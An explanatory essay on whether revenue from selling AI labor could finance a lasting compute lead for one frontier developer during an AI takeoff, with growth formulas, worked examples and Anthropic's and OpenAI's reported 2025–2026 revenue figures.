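# Revenue from AI labor as a source of a frontier developer's lead during takeoff

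## How selling AI labor could finance a lead

AI labor is work that AI systems do and that a customer would otherwise pay a person to do, such as writing software, answering support requests or checking contracts. Frontier developers, the companies that train models that are among the most capable available, sell it by the month, by the task, by the token (a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes), or by the agent (a system that works through a long job with little supervision). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, seem to take most of this market. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined revenue at about $100 billion a year by August 2026. A developer can spend such income on computing power to build a better model, then sell that model's work too. The question is whether one company could do this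 so much faster than its rivals that they never catch up.

The question matters most during a takeoff, the period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does much of the work of improving AI or of expanding the economy. A company six months behind its competitor ordinarily sells a slightly worse product, but during a takeoff six months might separate the two companies by as much as several years do now. A modest commercial lead could therefore matter far more if it came during a takeoff.

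### From one model to the next

Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, You and Bye describe the loop as "better AI begets more revenue begets more compute begets better AI". It starts when a developer releases a more capable model. The model can do jobs that the previous one did badly, or do them with less checking, so customers buy more work from the developer. Coding is a recent example. One explanation that You and Bye offer for the jump in revenue in 2026 is that coding agents had crossed a threshold of usefulness around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

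More paid work brings in more revenue, and the developer spends part of it on compute. Compute is the computing capacity that a developer owns or rents, counted in chips, in power or in dollars a year; in a restaurant it would be the kitchen, whose ovens and burners cap what anyone can cook in an evening. A developer uses it in two ways. Training produces the model, as a chef spends weeks working out a new dish. Inference runs the finished model for users, which is like cooking the dish again each time a table orders it. The cost of inference recurs with every order: ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, as an interviewee explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*

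Serving customers and developing new models compete for the same compute. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) puts the cost of serving customers at less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. This spending can lead to better models, and so to more revenue, because more compute lets a developer train larger models and run more experiments. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) credits the growth of compute with much of the progress in AI so far.

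Developers tend to announce their revenue as a run rate, which is recent revenue (usually one month's) scaled up to a year. An ice-cream stand that takes in $10,000 in July has a run rate of $120,000, even if it sells much less in January. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so a shop that spends $4 to make a $10 sandwich has a gross margin of 60 percent. Extra sales provide money to finance a lead if this margin is positive and use up money if it is negative. Anthropic's gross margin was negative 94 percent in 2024, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), which means the company paid $1.94 in server costs for every dollar it took in. Tom's Hardware estimates that 85 cents of each dollar remained after serving costs in the first half of 2026. The two calculations may not count the same costs, but the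 margin has clearly gone from negative to positive.

A developer's compute purchases are only loosely tied to its current revenue, because they depend as much on expected revenue and because much of the cash comes from lenders and investors. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that developers often have to buy capacity before they know how much demand they will have, and risk shrinking their margins if they buy too much or losing customers to a rival if they buy too little. Anthropic bought some of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In November 2025, with a revenue run rate below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion building program, and Epoch AI has since traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Lenders provided the money up front because Anthropic had promised years of lease payments, and because larger suppliers (Google and the chip designer Broadcom) agreed to cover part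 of the losses if the payments stopped. A year later Anthropic (2026) closed an offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, raising about $93.5 billion.

The business itself generates little cash compared with those sums. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the company's share prospectus, gives a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of 2026 and $131 billion in hand. For now, revenue matters mainly as evidence a developer can show to lenders and shareholders. Raising money from them lets the loop turn faster than profits alone would allow. But a rival with patient backers or a profitable search engine can buy the same chips while selling hardly any AI labor.

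Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once said he would rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center, because revenue shows up in black on an income statement and a data center in red (recalled in Fortune, 2026). The accounting is hard to fault, but revenue from AI labor gives a developer a lasting advantage only if the developer spends it on data centers.

### Why the loop must run faster for one developer

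A loop that speeds up every developer equally gives none of them a lead. Suppose a leader has twice the compute of its follower. If both triple their compute in a year, the leader still has twice as much. If the leader triples while the follower doubles, the leader has three times as much after one year and four and a half times as much after two. The ratio matters because each model generation has used a multiple of the previous one's compute, so a fixed number of extra chips matters less each time. According to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, training GPT-4 took nearly seventy times as many arithmetic operations as training GPT-3. In the same scenario, a fictional leader called OpenBrain builds the biggest data centers in the world while its competitors trail by three to nine months. The question is whether revenue from AI labor could make such a lead permanent.

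Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in 2026, even though Epoch AI estimates that it had significantly less compute at the end of 2025. Different accounting explains part of the gap. You and Bye note that Anthropic counts the full price of what it sells through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own cut. By the autumn, OpenAI was gaining ground again with its coding product Codex, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). This is a single episode from before any takeoff, but it is evidence against a loop that locks in whoever starts ahead.

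People worry that a widening lead could become a "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for an edge in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder take control of the world. Market dominance falls far short of this, because a dominant company is still subject to courts, governments and armies, all of which a holder of a decisive strategic advantage could override.

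To turn sales into a lead, a developer would have to spend the money on compute and use the compute to get ahead in capability. Writers on takeoff measure a lead in compute partly because outsiders can count it. They convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same total performance. Epoch AI, for instance, converted the power capacity that OpenAI disclosed into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Compute is also hard to copy, unlike a training method, which an engineer can take to a new employer. And once AI systems do research, compute limits how many AI researchers a developer can run. Writing for Epoch AI in October 2026, Jason Li and Lynette Bye argued that the compute now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

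The measure leaves out how well a developer uses its chips, so a follower with better algorithms could be closer than a chip count implies. It can also overstate the leader's position. Epoch AI thinks that most of the world's AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a developer could buy more chips than any direct rival and still hold a modest fraction of the world's total.

### Three loops with similar names

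People who write about takeoff describe several feedback loops, and it is easy to misapply an argument about one loop to another.

The revenue loop depends on outsiders, since customers have to keep buying the AI labor and suppliers have to deliver chips.

In the software loop, a developer uses its own AI systems to write training code, plan experiments and find more efficient algorithms, and the resulting model is better at all three. The loop doesn't require revenue from customers or, at least for a while, new chips. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", by which the company means using AI to improve AI rather than reinvesting revenue from sales. He says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

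In the chip loop, AI systems design better chips and help build the factories, data centers and power plants needed to produce more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, 2025) divides this loop into chip technology and chip production, and treats software as a third loop. The paper argues that an explosion in software alone would probably concentrate power in one company or country, whereas one that also included chip production would involve many industries and countries.

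Their loops do not include revenue, which makes sense because in the short run, money from AI labor only gives the developer that earns it a larger share of existing chips. It raises the total number of chips later, as manufacturers respond to demand. The revenue loop is therefore the most directly competitive of the three. This section focuses on it and discusses the others where they change its speed.

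Revenue can pay for the compute that runs the software loop, and the software loop can produce a better model to sell. But the two also compete for chips, because a chip serving customers can't run experiments at the same time. A fast software loop might even outpace the revenue loop. If a developer has to order capacity a year or more ahead, a six-month takeoff would end before the chips bought with its proceeds arrived. A leader in a hurry would have to rent existing machines, and their owners could charge more because they would know how badly it wanted them.

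### What has to go right

Sales of AI labor can put one developer ahead only if several conditions hold in sequence, and hold more fully for the leader than for the follower.

The loop depends on buyers paying well for AI labor. A model that does a month of an engineer's work adds little to the loop if that work sells for a few dollars. Customers have already shown some resistance to spending. Hindustan Times reports that after a brief craze earlier in 2026 for using as many tokens as possible, companies began to watch their AI spending and set limits for their engineers.

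Selling AI labor can finance a lead only if rivals don't undercut the leader, and the leader's best customers can also threaten its revenue by building their own tools. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's technology but have recently pushed their staff to use in-house tools. OpenAI has cut the prices of its cheaper models and told investors that it might cut prices further, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

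When prices fall, revenue grows only if sales volume rises by a larger factor. David Roodman and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI estimate a thirteenfold fall in the price of AI in a year. At that rate, a developer selling the same work would need to sell thirteen times as much after a year to keep its revenue constant. OpenAI says its price cuts increased usage, which is encouraging but weak evidence that revenue grew, since usage can rise while revenue falls.

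Firms must also adopt AI labor quickly. You and Bye separate two sources of revenue growth: improvements in model capabilities and diffusion, the spread of a technology among those who could use it. Diffusion slows after a few years. Revenue could keep climbing steeply if each new level of capability starts a fresh wave of adoption, but nobody yet knows whether it does. The distinction matters especially during a takeoff, because a model can improve within weeks, before a large company has finished changing its procurement rules.

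The developer must then keep the money. Almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and Tom's Hardware finds that partner fees and marketing cut the 85 cents left from each dollar to 66. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that all three companies sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with Anthropic, and that Amazon and Google also own part of it. A good part of what the leader earns therefore goes to companies that train their own models.

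Finally, a developer must be able to turn its revenue into chips. Anthropic's compute spending fell from 251 percent of sales in early 2025 to 48 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue was arriving faster than the company turned it into compute, even though it said customers wanted more than it could serve. Anthropic then rented capacity at short notice to catch up, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links these rentals to the company's return to losses in the third quarter. One such contract, with SpaceX, costs about $3.1 billion a month.

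The longer contracts carry a different risk, because a developer may struggle to pay what it owes if growth stalls. By November 2026 Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). That year's bill is slightly more than four times the company's third-quarter revenue. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) says Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. But a developer that waits instead of securing chips this far ahead has to bid for whatever is left, and when chip factories cannot expand output for a year, higher bids mostly raise the rent on existing chips.

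## The arithmetic of reinvested revenue

The lead that one developer can gain over another from revenue depends on a few quantities. Suppose a developer rents $10 billion of compute a year and uses half to serve customers and half for research. Each dollar of serving compute earns $7.50, so the developer takes in $37.5 billion. It spends 80 percent of that, or $30 billion, on compute for the following year, which triples its compute.

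Those numbers and the others in the worked examples here are illustrative. Any figure from a company's accounts or an analyst's estimate appears with its source.

### One developer's growth

A developer's yearly compute budget, *B*, is

B = k·R + F

where *R* is revenue, *k* is the reinvestment share (the fraction of revenue that goes to compute) and *F* is outside money from investors, lenders or a parent company. If a unit of compute rents for *p* a year, the budget pays for

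C = B / p

units. A share *u* of the compute serves customers, and each serving unit earns *r* a year, so

R = r·u·C

Now let this year's revenue pay for next year's compute. Without outside money, the developer's compute multiplies each year by

g = k·u·r / p

In the example, the growth factor is 0.8 × 0.5 × 7.5 = 3. Outside money adds F/(p·C) to the factor, so it matters most to a small company. An extra $5 billion adds 0.5 for a developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute, but only 0.05 for one that spends $100 billion. The formula holds *p* fixed, although in practice heavy buying pushes rents up.

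Two companies could differ on every one of these quantities. The reinvestment share, for example, depends on what else a company has to pay for. Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but $1.1 billion of that was stock-based pay (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). The rest was less than 4 percent of revenue. A developer whose shares appealed less to engineers would have to pay them more in cash, leaving less for chips.

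Revenue per serving unit, *r*, depends on what customers will pay for the work and how much work the developer gets out of each chip. A better model can raise *r*, as can software that runs the same model on fewer chips. The rent depends on when and how the developer signs its contracts, or whether it owns its chips. The serving share depends partly on the developer's choice and partly on how many customers it has.

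The growth factor is several terms multiplied together, so a leader doesn't need a large advantage in any one of them. If it reinvests a 15 percent larger share of its revenue than the follower, devotes a 15 percent larger share of its compute to customers, and earns 15 percent more from each serving unit, its growth factor is 52 percent higher. But disadvantages multiply too, so a company with a much better product can lose its whole advantage if it pays more for chips and keeps less of its revenue to reinvest.

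### The reported ratio

Outsiders can check one part of the formula, *u·r/p*, which is revenue per dollar of compute. PYMNTS put this at about $1.70 for Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, which implies that compute spending was about 59 percent of revenue. The accounts Anthropic later published for the quarter showed a ratio of $1.72 and a share of 58 percent.

The reinvestment share in the formula is next year's compute budget divided by this year's revenue. The 58 percent figure can't serve as that share because it is compute spending divided by revenue in the same quarter. This makes it the inverse of the ratio of revenue to compute spending, so multiplying the two always gives a growth factor of one.

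If Anthropic could put every dollar of revenue into the next year's compute, its growth factor would be 1.72, but it also has to pay staff and partners. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, gives an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent for the quarter, excluding stock-based pay and non-cash donations. Adding that to the 58 percent already going to compute makes 73 percent available, for a growth factor of 0.73 × 1.72, or about 1.26. The second quarter's figures give about 1.4. On these numbers, revenue alone would let Anthropic expand its compute by 25 to 40 percent a year, far short of tripling it.

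The ratio has changed too much for 1.72 to be treated as a constant. Tom's Hardware gives $0.40 for early 2025 and $2.08 for the second quarter of 2026. At $0.40, a developer without outside money would have had to cut its compute by at least 60 percent the following year. Part of the rise came from surging demand for capacity that Anthropic had already ordered, so the company can't count on earning as much per dollar from additional capacity.

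Anthropic attributes the fall from $2.08 to $1.72 mainly to short-term compute, which cost significantly more than compute under its long contracts. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute, about half of the quarter's bill. The company hasn't published the premium, but a premium of around 50 percent would explain the whole fall if the second quarter's bill included little short-term compute.

Sacra warns against reading the ratio as a gross margin, since the compute bill also covers research. Including research makes the ratio more useful for the growth calculation, because a developer has to pay for its research chips as well as its serving chips.

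### Two developers

A hypothetical follower has the same compute, serving share and reinvestment share as the leader in the opening example. Its model is somewhat worse, so each dollar of serving compute earns $5 instead of $7.50. Its growth factor is 0.8 × 0.5 × 5, or 2. Both companies earn more per dollar of compute than Anthropic has reported in any quarter, so the example's assumptions favor a strong revenue loop.

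Each year the leader's compute, divided by the follower's, grows by the ratio of the two growth factors:

(leader's C / follower's C) after *t* years = (starting ratio) × (g of leader / g of follower)^t

With growth factors of 3 and 2, the ratio grows by half each year. Starting from equal compute, the leader has three times as much when 1.5^t = 3, which gives

t = ln 3 / ln 1.5 ≈ 2.7 years

A leader that starts with half the follower's compute needs 1.7 years to catch up and 4.4 years to reach the threefold lead. This case matters because the developer with the best-selling product may not have the most chips, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed in 2026.

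The table shows the example over four years, along with three variations. The figures are illustrative and are in billions of dollars of compute a year.

| Year | Leader, tripling | Leader, tripling once and then doubling | Follower, doubling | Follower with $10 billion a year of outside money | Follower with $40 billion a year of outside money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
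| 1 | 30 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 70 | 160 |
| 3 | 270 | 120 | 80 | 150 | 360 |
| 4 | 810 | 240 | 160 | 310 | 760 |

Suppose the follower catches up on quality after a year, and both companies double their compute every year from then on. The leader keeps one and a half times the follower's compute indefinitely, and the follower reaches each level of compute about seven months after the leader. A lead of that size could still matter a lot in a takeoff, but developers sometimes have one as large today. For the leader to gain a threefold lead in a single year, its growth factor would have to be three times the follower's, for instance sixfold against twofold.

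The result therefore depends as much on how long the advantage lasts as on its size. If growth speeds up as a company gets bigger, however, an early lead could widen without any further advantage. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* makes this argument for national economies.

A follower that raises $10 billion a year in outside money, as much as it spent on compute at the start, stays level for the first year and then falls behind. The leader reaches a threefold lead after 4.4 years, compared with 2.7 years without the outside money. A fixed subsidy only delays the leader's advance because the leader's purchases keep multiplying while the subsidy stays the same. To stay level throughout, the follower would need $10 billion for the first year's growth, $30 billion for the second and $90 billion for the third.

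With $40 billion a year, the follower is ahead of the leader until the fourth year despite its worse product. A company with a large, profitable business elsewhere could be in this position. The leader builds a threefold lead after about 6.7 years, but by then it is spending $15 trillion a year on compute. That is close to a third of all human wages, which Dwarkesh Patel put at around $50 trillion a year when he interviewed Dario Amodei for the Dwarkesh Podcast in early 2026. Amodei expected AI to raise economic growth to perhaps 10 or 20 percent a year, and pointed out that compute can't keep tripling in an economy that grows much more slowly. A leader that needs six or seven years of tripling to pull well ahead of a rich rival will probably reach the limits of the economy first.

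The leader's sales also help it raise outside money, but the terms depend on who backs the borrower. Epoch AI found that investors in one of Anthropic's chip financings wanted 8.5 percent interest on the part that Broadcom didn't guarantee. They accepted 5.75 percent on most of the guaranteed part, which they would also get back sooner in a default. A follower owned by a large, profitable company might get the better terms without an outside guarantee. Repaying loans also slows later growth, because it takes money that would otherwise have gone to new compute.

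### Serving customers or doing research

A developer that only wanted to maximize next year's compute would use all its current compute to serve customers, since the growth factor rises with *u*, but that would leave none for research.

Research compute this year is (1 − u)·C. If the serving share stays the same, research compute next year is

(1 − u)·g·C = u·(1 − u)·(k·r / p)·C

The product u·(1 − u) is largest when *u* is one half. Take the leader with its $10 billion of compute:

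- If a quarter serves customers, it does $7.5 billion of research this year. It can afford $15 billion of compute next year, and $11.25 billion of that goes to research.
- If half serves customers, it does $5 billion of research this year and $15 billion next year.
- If three quarters serve customers, it does only $2.5 billion of research this year. Next year it has $45 billion of compute, but it still does only $11.25 billion of research.

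A developer that looks further ahead should sell more now. Research compute after *n* years is proportional to (1 − u)·u^n, which is largest when u = n/(n + 1). That is two thirds for a horizon of two years and three quarters for a horizon of three. A developer that expects the decisive research to happen within months has little reason to serve customers, because the money would arrive too late to be useful. A company that believed a takeoff had begun might therefore deliberately let its revenue loop slow.

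The weakest assumption in these formulas is that *r* is fixed. A developer that stopped doing research would soon have an outdated model that few people would pay for. If *r* is proportional to (1 − u)^a, where *a* measures how strongly research raises earnings, then the growth factor is proportional to u·(1 − u)^a and peaks at u = 1/(1 + a). For example, if a 10 percent increase in research compute raises earnings per serving unit by about 5 percent, then *a* is about one half, and the developer's compute grows fastest when two thirds of it serves customers.

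Amodei reaches a similar conclusion without the algebra. He argues that a company that only trained models would have no revenue and couldn't raise money for the next year's compute, while a company that only served customers would fall behind and lose them. He also thinks research has strongly diminishing returns. In his example, a developer with $100 billion of compute raises its research share from 50 to 70 percent, which makes the training effort only 1.4 times larger. He suggests the extra $20 billion might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. Dwarkesh Patel objected that if AI progress is fast and more compute speeds it up, a developer should put more than half into research and forgo the profit. Their disagreement is essentially about how much an extra unit of research is worth, and nobody outside the companies has good data on that.

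Anthropic's accounts show its compute spending shifting toward research. Tom's Hardware calculates that serving customers took at most 44 percent of that spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27 percent a year later. Over the same period, revenue per dollar of serving cost rose sixfold, from about $1.14 to $6.84. Anthropic used part of this gain to increase research's share of compute spending instead of growing revenue faster.

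In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Dylan Patel*, Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that Anthropic can spend $10 on serving capacity, earn up to $50 and put the profit into training. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company could earn billions of dollars more if its own employees stopped using its models, according to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*.

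The developer doesn't fully control the serving share, however. Amodei says a company decides how much compute to buy, and demand then determines how much is left for research. In his simplified model of the industry, a developer pays $100 billion for compute, and the half that serves customers brings in $150 billion. That is $1.50 of revenue per dollar of total compute, fairly close to what Anthropic later reported.

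Suppose two developers each have that much compute. One has a hit product, uses $70 billion of its compute to serve customers, and earns $210 billion. The other's product disappoints, so it uses only $30 billion to serve customers and earns $90 billion. That year, the developer with the hit has $30 billion of compute left for research, while its rival has $70 billion. The more successful developer can buy far more compute the next year, unless its rival has used the extra research compute to build a better model by then.

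### Waiting for the chips

So far a year has passed between earning the money and running the chips it pays for. Amodei says that building and reserving a data center takes one to two years. With a two-year wait, compute multiplies by *g* every two years, so the yearly growth factor is the square root of *g*. More generally, with a delay of *D* years,

yearly growth factor = g^(1/D)

The leader in the example then grows by a factor of 1.73 a year instead of 3, and the follower by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2. The leader takes 5.4 years to reach a threefold lead instead of 2.7.

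The two companies can also face different delays, which can matter more than the quality of their products. If the leader earns 50% more from every serving unit but waits two years for its chips while the follower waits one, the leader grows by a factor of 1.73 a year and falls behind the follower, which doubles. The leader keeps its advantage only if its own wait is shorter than about 19 months. A follower that already has sites, power connections and a place in the queue for chips could therefore make up for a worse model.

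A developer can shorten the wait by ordering chips before it has earned the money for them, as Anthropic has done on a large scale. Anthropic pays for most of its contracted compute as it becomes available, so much of a year's bill comes out of that year's revenue. According to Sacra, it spent $18.8 billion on compute in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion in the same months of 2025. That is about four times its revenue for all of 2025. A developer that earned the money before ordering, as in the formula, could not have grown nearly as fast.

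A developer has to order compute well in advance, so it has to predict its revenue, and a wrong guess can ruin it. Amodei illustrated the risk with Anthropic, which began 2026 with annualized revenue of about $10 billion after growing roughly tenfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion of compute a year and revenue came to $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion.

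A cautious leader therefore orders less compute than its best guess justifies, while a follower with a rich parent company can afford to order more. Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds" but not for another year of tenfold growth.

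## How fast the revenue of frontier developers has grown

Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to about $81 billion on October 31, 2026. This was close to another year of tenfold growth, for which Anthropic had not bought enough compute. OpenAI grew more slowly from a larger base, and the press reported two figures for its September run rate, $20 billion apart.

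The table lists revenue figures by date, with the type of source for each. Securities filings deserve the most trust because companies are legally liable for what they put in them. An unnamed source may just be repeating someone else's calculation, which seems to have happened with OpenAI.

| Date | Developer | Figure, in billions of dollars | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Anthropic | Run rate: about 1 | Company statement |
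| August 2025 | Anthropic | Run rate: 5 | Company statement |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Run rate: 13 | Analysts' compilation |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | Run rate: about 9 | Press report |
| Start of 2026 | OpenAI | Run rate: 20 | Press report |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate: 14 | Company statement |
| January–March 2026 | Anthropic | Quarterly revenue: 4.73 | Filing |
| January–March 2026 | OpenAI | Quarterly revenue: 5.7 | Press report |
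| April 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate: about 30 | Company statement |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate: 47 | Company statement |
| April–June 2026 | Anthropic | Quarterly revenue: 11.56 | Filing |
| April–June 2026 | OpenAI | Quarterly revenue: 6.7 | Press report |
| End of July 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate: 65 | Unnamed source |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Run rate: over 40 | Leaked internal message |
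| September 2026 | OpenAI | Run rate: nearly 70 (published September 29) | Unnamed sources |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Run rate: almost 50 (published October 8) | Unnamed source, later the finance chief |
| September 30, 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate: about 71 | Filing |
| July–September 2026 | Anthropic | Quarterly revenue: 16.96 | Filing |
| July–September 2026 | OpenAI | Quarterly revenue: 10 | Unnamed source |
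| October 31, 2026 | Anthropic | Run rate: about 81 | Filing |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | Run rate: 50 | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic tended to publish a run rate when it raised money. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* gives run rates of $1 billion and $5 billion, Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) gives $14 billion, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives $47 billion. The company's own forecasts were too low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*, Anthropic told investors to expect a run rate above $50 billion by the end of July, and it seems to have reached $65 billion.

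### Run rates and booked revenue

Anthropic calculates its run-rate revenue by annualizing customers' usage charges from the latest 28 days and their subscription charges from one month. A customer that spends $28 million on usage in 28 days adds $365 million to the run rate, even if it stops buying the next day. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic warns that nobody outside the company has verified the underlying data and that the run rate is neither revenue nor a forecast. OpenAI uses a similar measure, which combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage.

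Booked revenue is what a company records in its accounts for a period that has ended. A fast-growing company's booked revenue for a year is far below its latest run rate. Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* reports that Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in 2025, which is about half its run rate at the end of that year. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) predicted that the gap between run rate and booked revenue would be the most discussed line in the prospectus.

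Most of the gap came from timing. If revenue rises steadily during a quarter, four times the quarter's revenue should be close to the run rate in the middle of it. The Next Web's *Anthropic's quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* applied this check to the second quarter of 2026 and got $46 billion, close to the $47 billion that Anthropic had announced in May. The check also works for the third quarter. Four times that quarter's revenue of $16.96 billion is about $68 billion, which is between the $65 billion that Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) gave for the end of July and the $71 billion that Anthropic filed for the end of September. The unnamed source behind the $65 billion was therefore probably right.

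Early reports of Anthropic's quarterly results have also proved accurate. In August, Fortune (2026) published first-quarter revenue of $4.73 billion from investor documents, and the filing later gave the same number. The preliminary third-quarter figure in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B* (Wheatley, 2026) was within 1 percent of the final one.

### Two figures for OpenAI's September

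On September 29, the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. Nine days later, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion.

The discrepancy comes mainly from cloud sales, which Anthropic counts at full price. OpenAI counts only its own cut, according to You and Bye, or leaves such sales out of its run rate altogether, according to Reuters. Either way, OpenAI's figure is lower than it would be under Anthropic's method.

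Attempts to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method produced an estimate of $40 billion for August, according to a Financial Times account carried in Asianet Newsable's *MSFT, ORCL, NVDA, QQQ In Focus*. OpenAI then told investors that its revenue had grown by 70 percent. They applied that percentage to the $40 billion and got $68 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap*.

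OpenAI's booked revenue supports this account. If its annual run rate grew by 70 percent to $50 billion at the end of September, it started from about $29 billion. If that growth took place over roughly the third quarter, the run rate averaged about $40 billion, equivalent to $10 billion a quarter. OpenAI booked $10 billion that quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*. Its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion is equivalent to $27 billion a year, which also suggests that its run rate that summer, by its own method, was nearer to $29 billion than $40 billion. In November, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, publicly put the September figure at close to $50 billion.

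Two details fit less well. Axios found the $40 billion figure in an internal message from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, so investors weren't the only people using it. Business Standard's *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, says OpenAI itself had indicated a figure approaching $70 billion at an investor event. Perhaps the company used the larger number to compare itself with Anthropic and didn't make clear how it was calculated.

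If the restatement was sound, the $70 billion is the figure to compare with Anthropic's $71 billion at the end of September, and customers were then spending about as much on OpenAI's products as on Anthropic's. But applying 70 percent growth to the restated figure assumes that sales through partners grew as fast as OpenAI's own revenue. Outsiders can't check that assumption because OpenAI hasn't published its accounts.

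Anthropic's revenue can also be restated by OpenAI's method. Business Standard reports that about half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through cloud partners, which kept about 16 percent of those sales. Subtracting their fees at the same rates would reduce third-quarter revenue from $17 billion to $15.6 billion. Excluding cloud sales entirely would leave about $8.5 billion, less than OpenAI's $10 billion. Subtracting only the fees seems fairer, because Anthropic keeps the other 84 percent of cloud sales. The resulting figure is also more useful for the revenue loop, since a developer can't buy chips with fees that its cloud partners keep.

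### The two companies together

A developer can grow by taking its rival's customers. If a bank moves $100 million of yearly spending from ChatGPT to Claude, Anthropic's revenue rises but the bank spends no more on AI than before. To remove this effect, You and Bye add the two companies' run rates together:

- $2.1 billion at the start of 2024
- $6.5 billion at the start of 2025, a growth factor of 3.1
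- $30 billion at the start of 2026, a growth factor of 4.7
- $105 billion by August 2026, an annualized growth factor of 7.5

The combined run rate rose 3.5-fold between the start of 2026 and August. At that pace, it would grow 7.5-fold over a full year.

The $105 billion is the sum of Anthropic's $65 billion and OpenAI's $40 billion, so it is also affected by the problem with OpenAI's August figure. Using $29 billion for OpenAI lowers the total to $94 billion and the annualized growth factor from 7.5 to a little over 6. OpenAI's own growth over the year to August falls from threefold to a bit more than twofold, assuming that the $13 billion figure for August 2025 excluded the partners' share. Epoch AI's main finding still holds, because a growth factor of 6 is well above the 4.7 of 2025.

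Quarterly revenue figures don't depend on the disputed run rates. OpenAI took in $5.7 billion, $6.7 billion and $10 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. Adding Anthropic's revenue gives about $10.4 billion, $18.3 billion and $27 billion, although the two companies account for revenue differently. Combined revenue grew by 75 percent in the second quarter and 48 percent in the third, while Anthropic's revenue alone grew by 144 percent and then 47 percent. Some of Anthropic's growth in the second quarter may have been spending that moved from OpenAI, and OpenAI may have won some of it back in the third.

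A chart in the Wall Street Journal also suggests that customers move back and forth. *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a market commentary reposted by Freedom Bunker, describes the chart as showing that OpenAI's share of what businesses spent on the two companies rose from about 20 percent in January to nearly 60 percent after the launch of GPT-6 in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. The chart probably exaggerates how readily a large company would change supplier, because its data come from OpenRouter, a service where software developers can buy many companies' models and switch easily between them.

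Anthropic's revenue growth seems to have come more from existing customers than from new ones. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September, so existing customers were spending about nine times as much as before. Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months had grown about thirteenfold. If both figures cover the same customers and period, roughly two thirds of revenue came from customers Anthropic already had a year earlier. Existing customers might have funded the increase by spending less on OpenAI.

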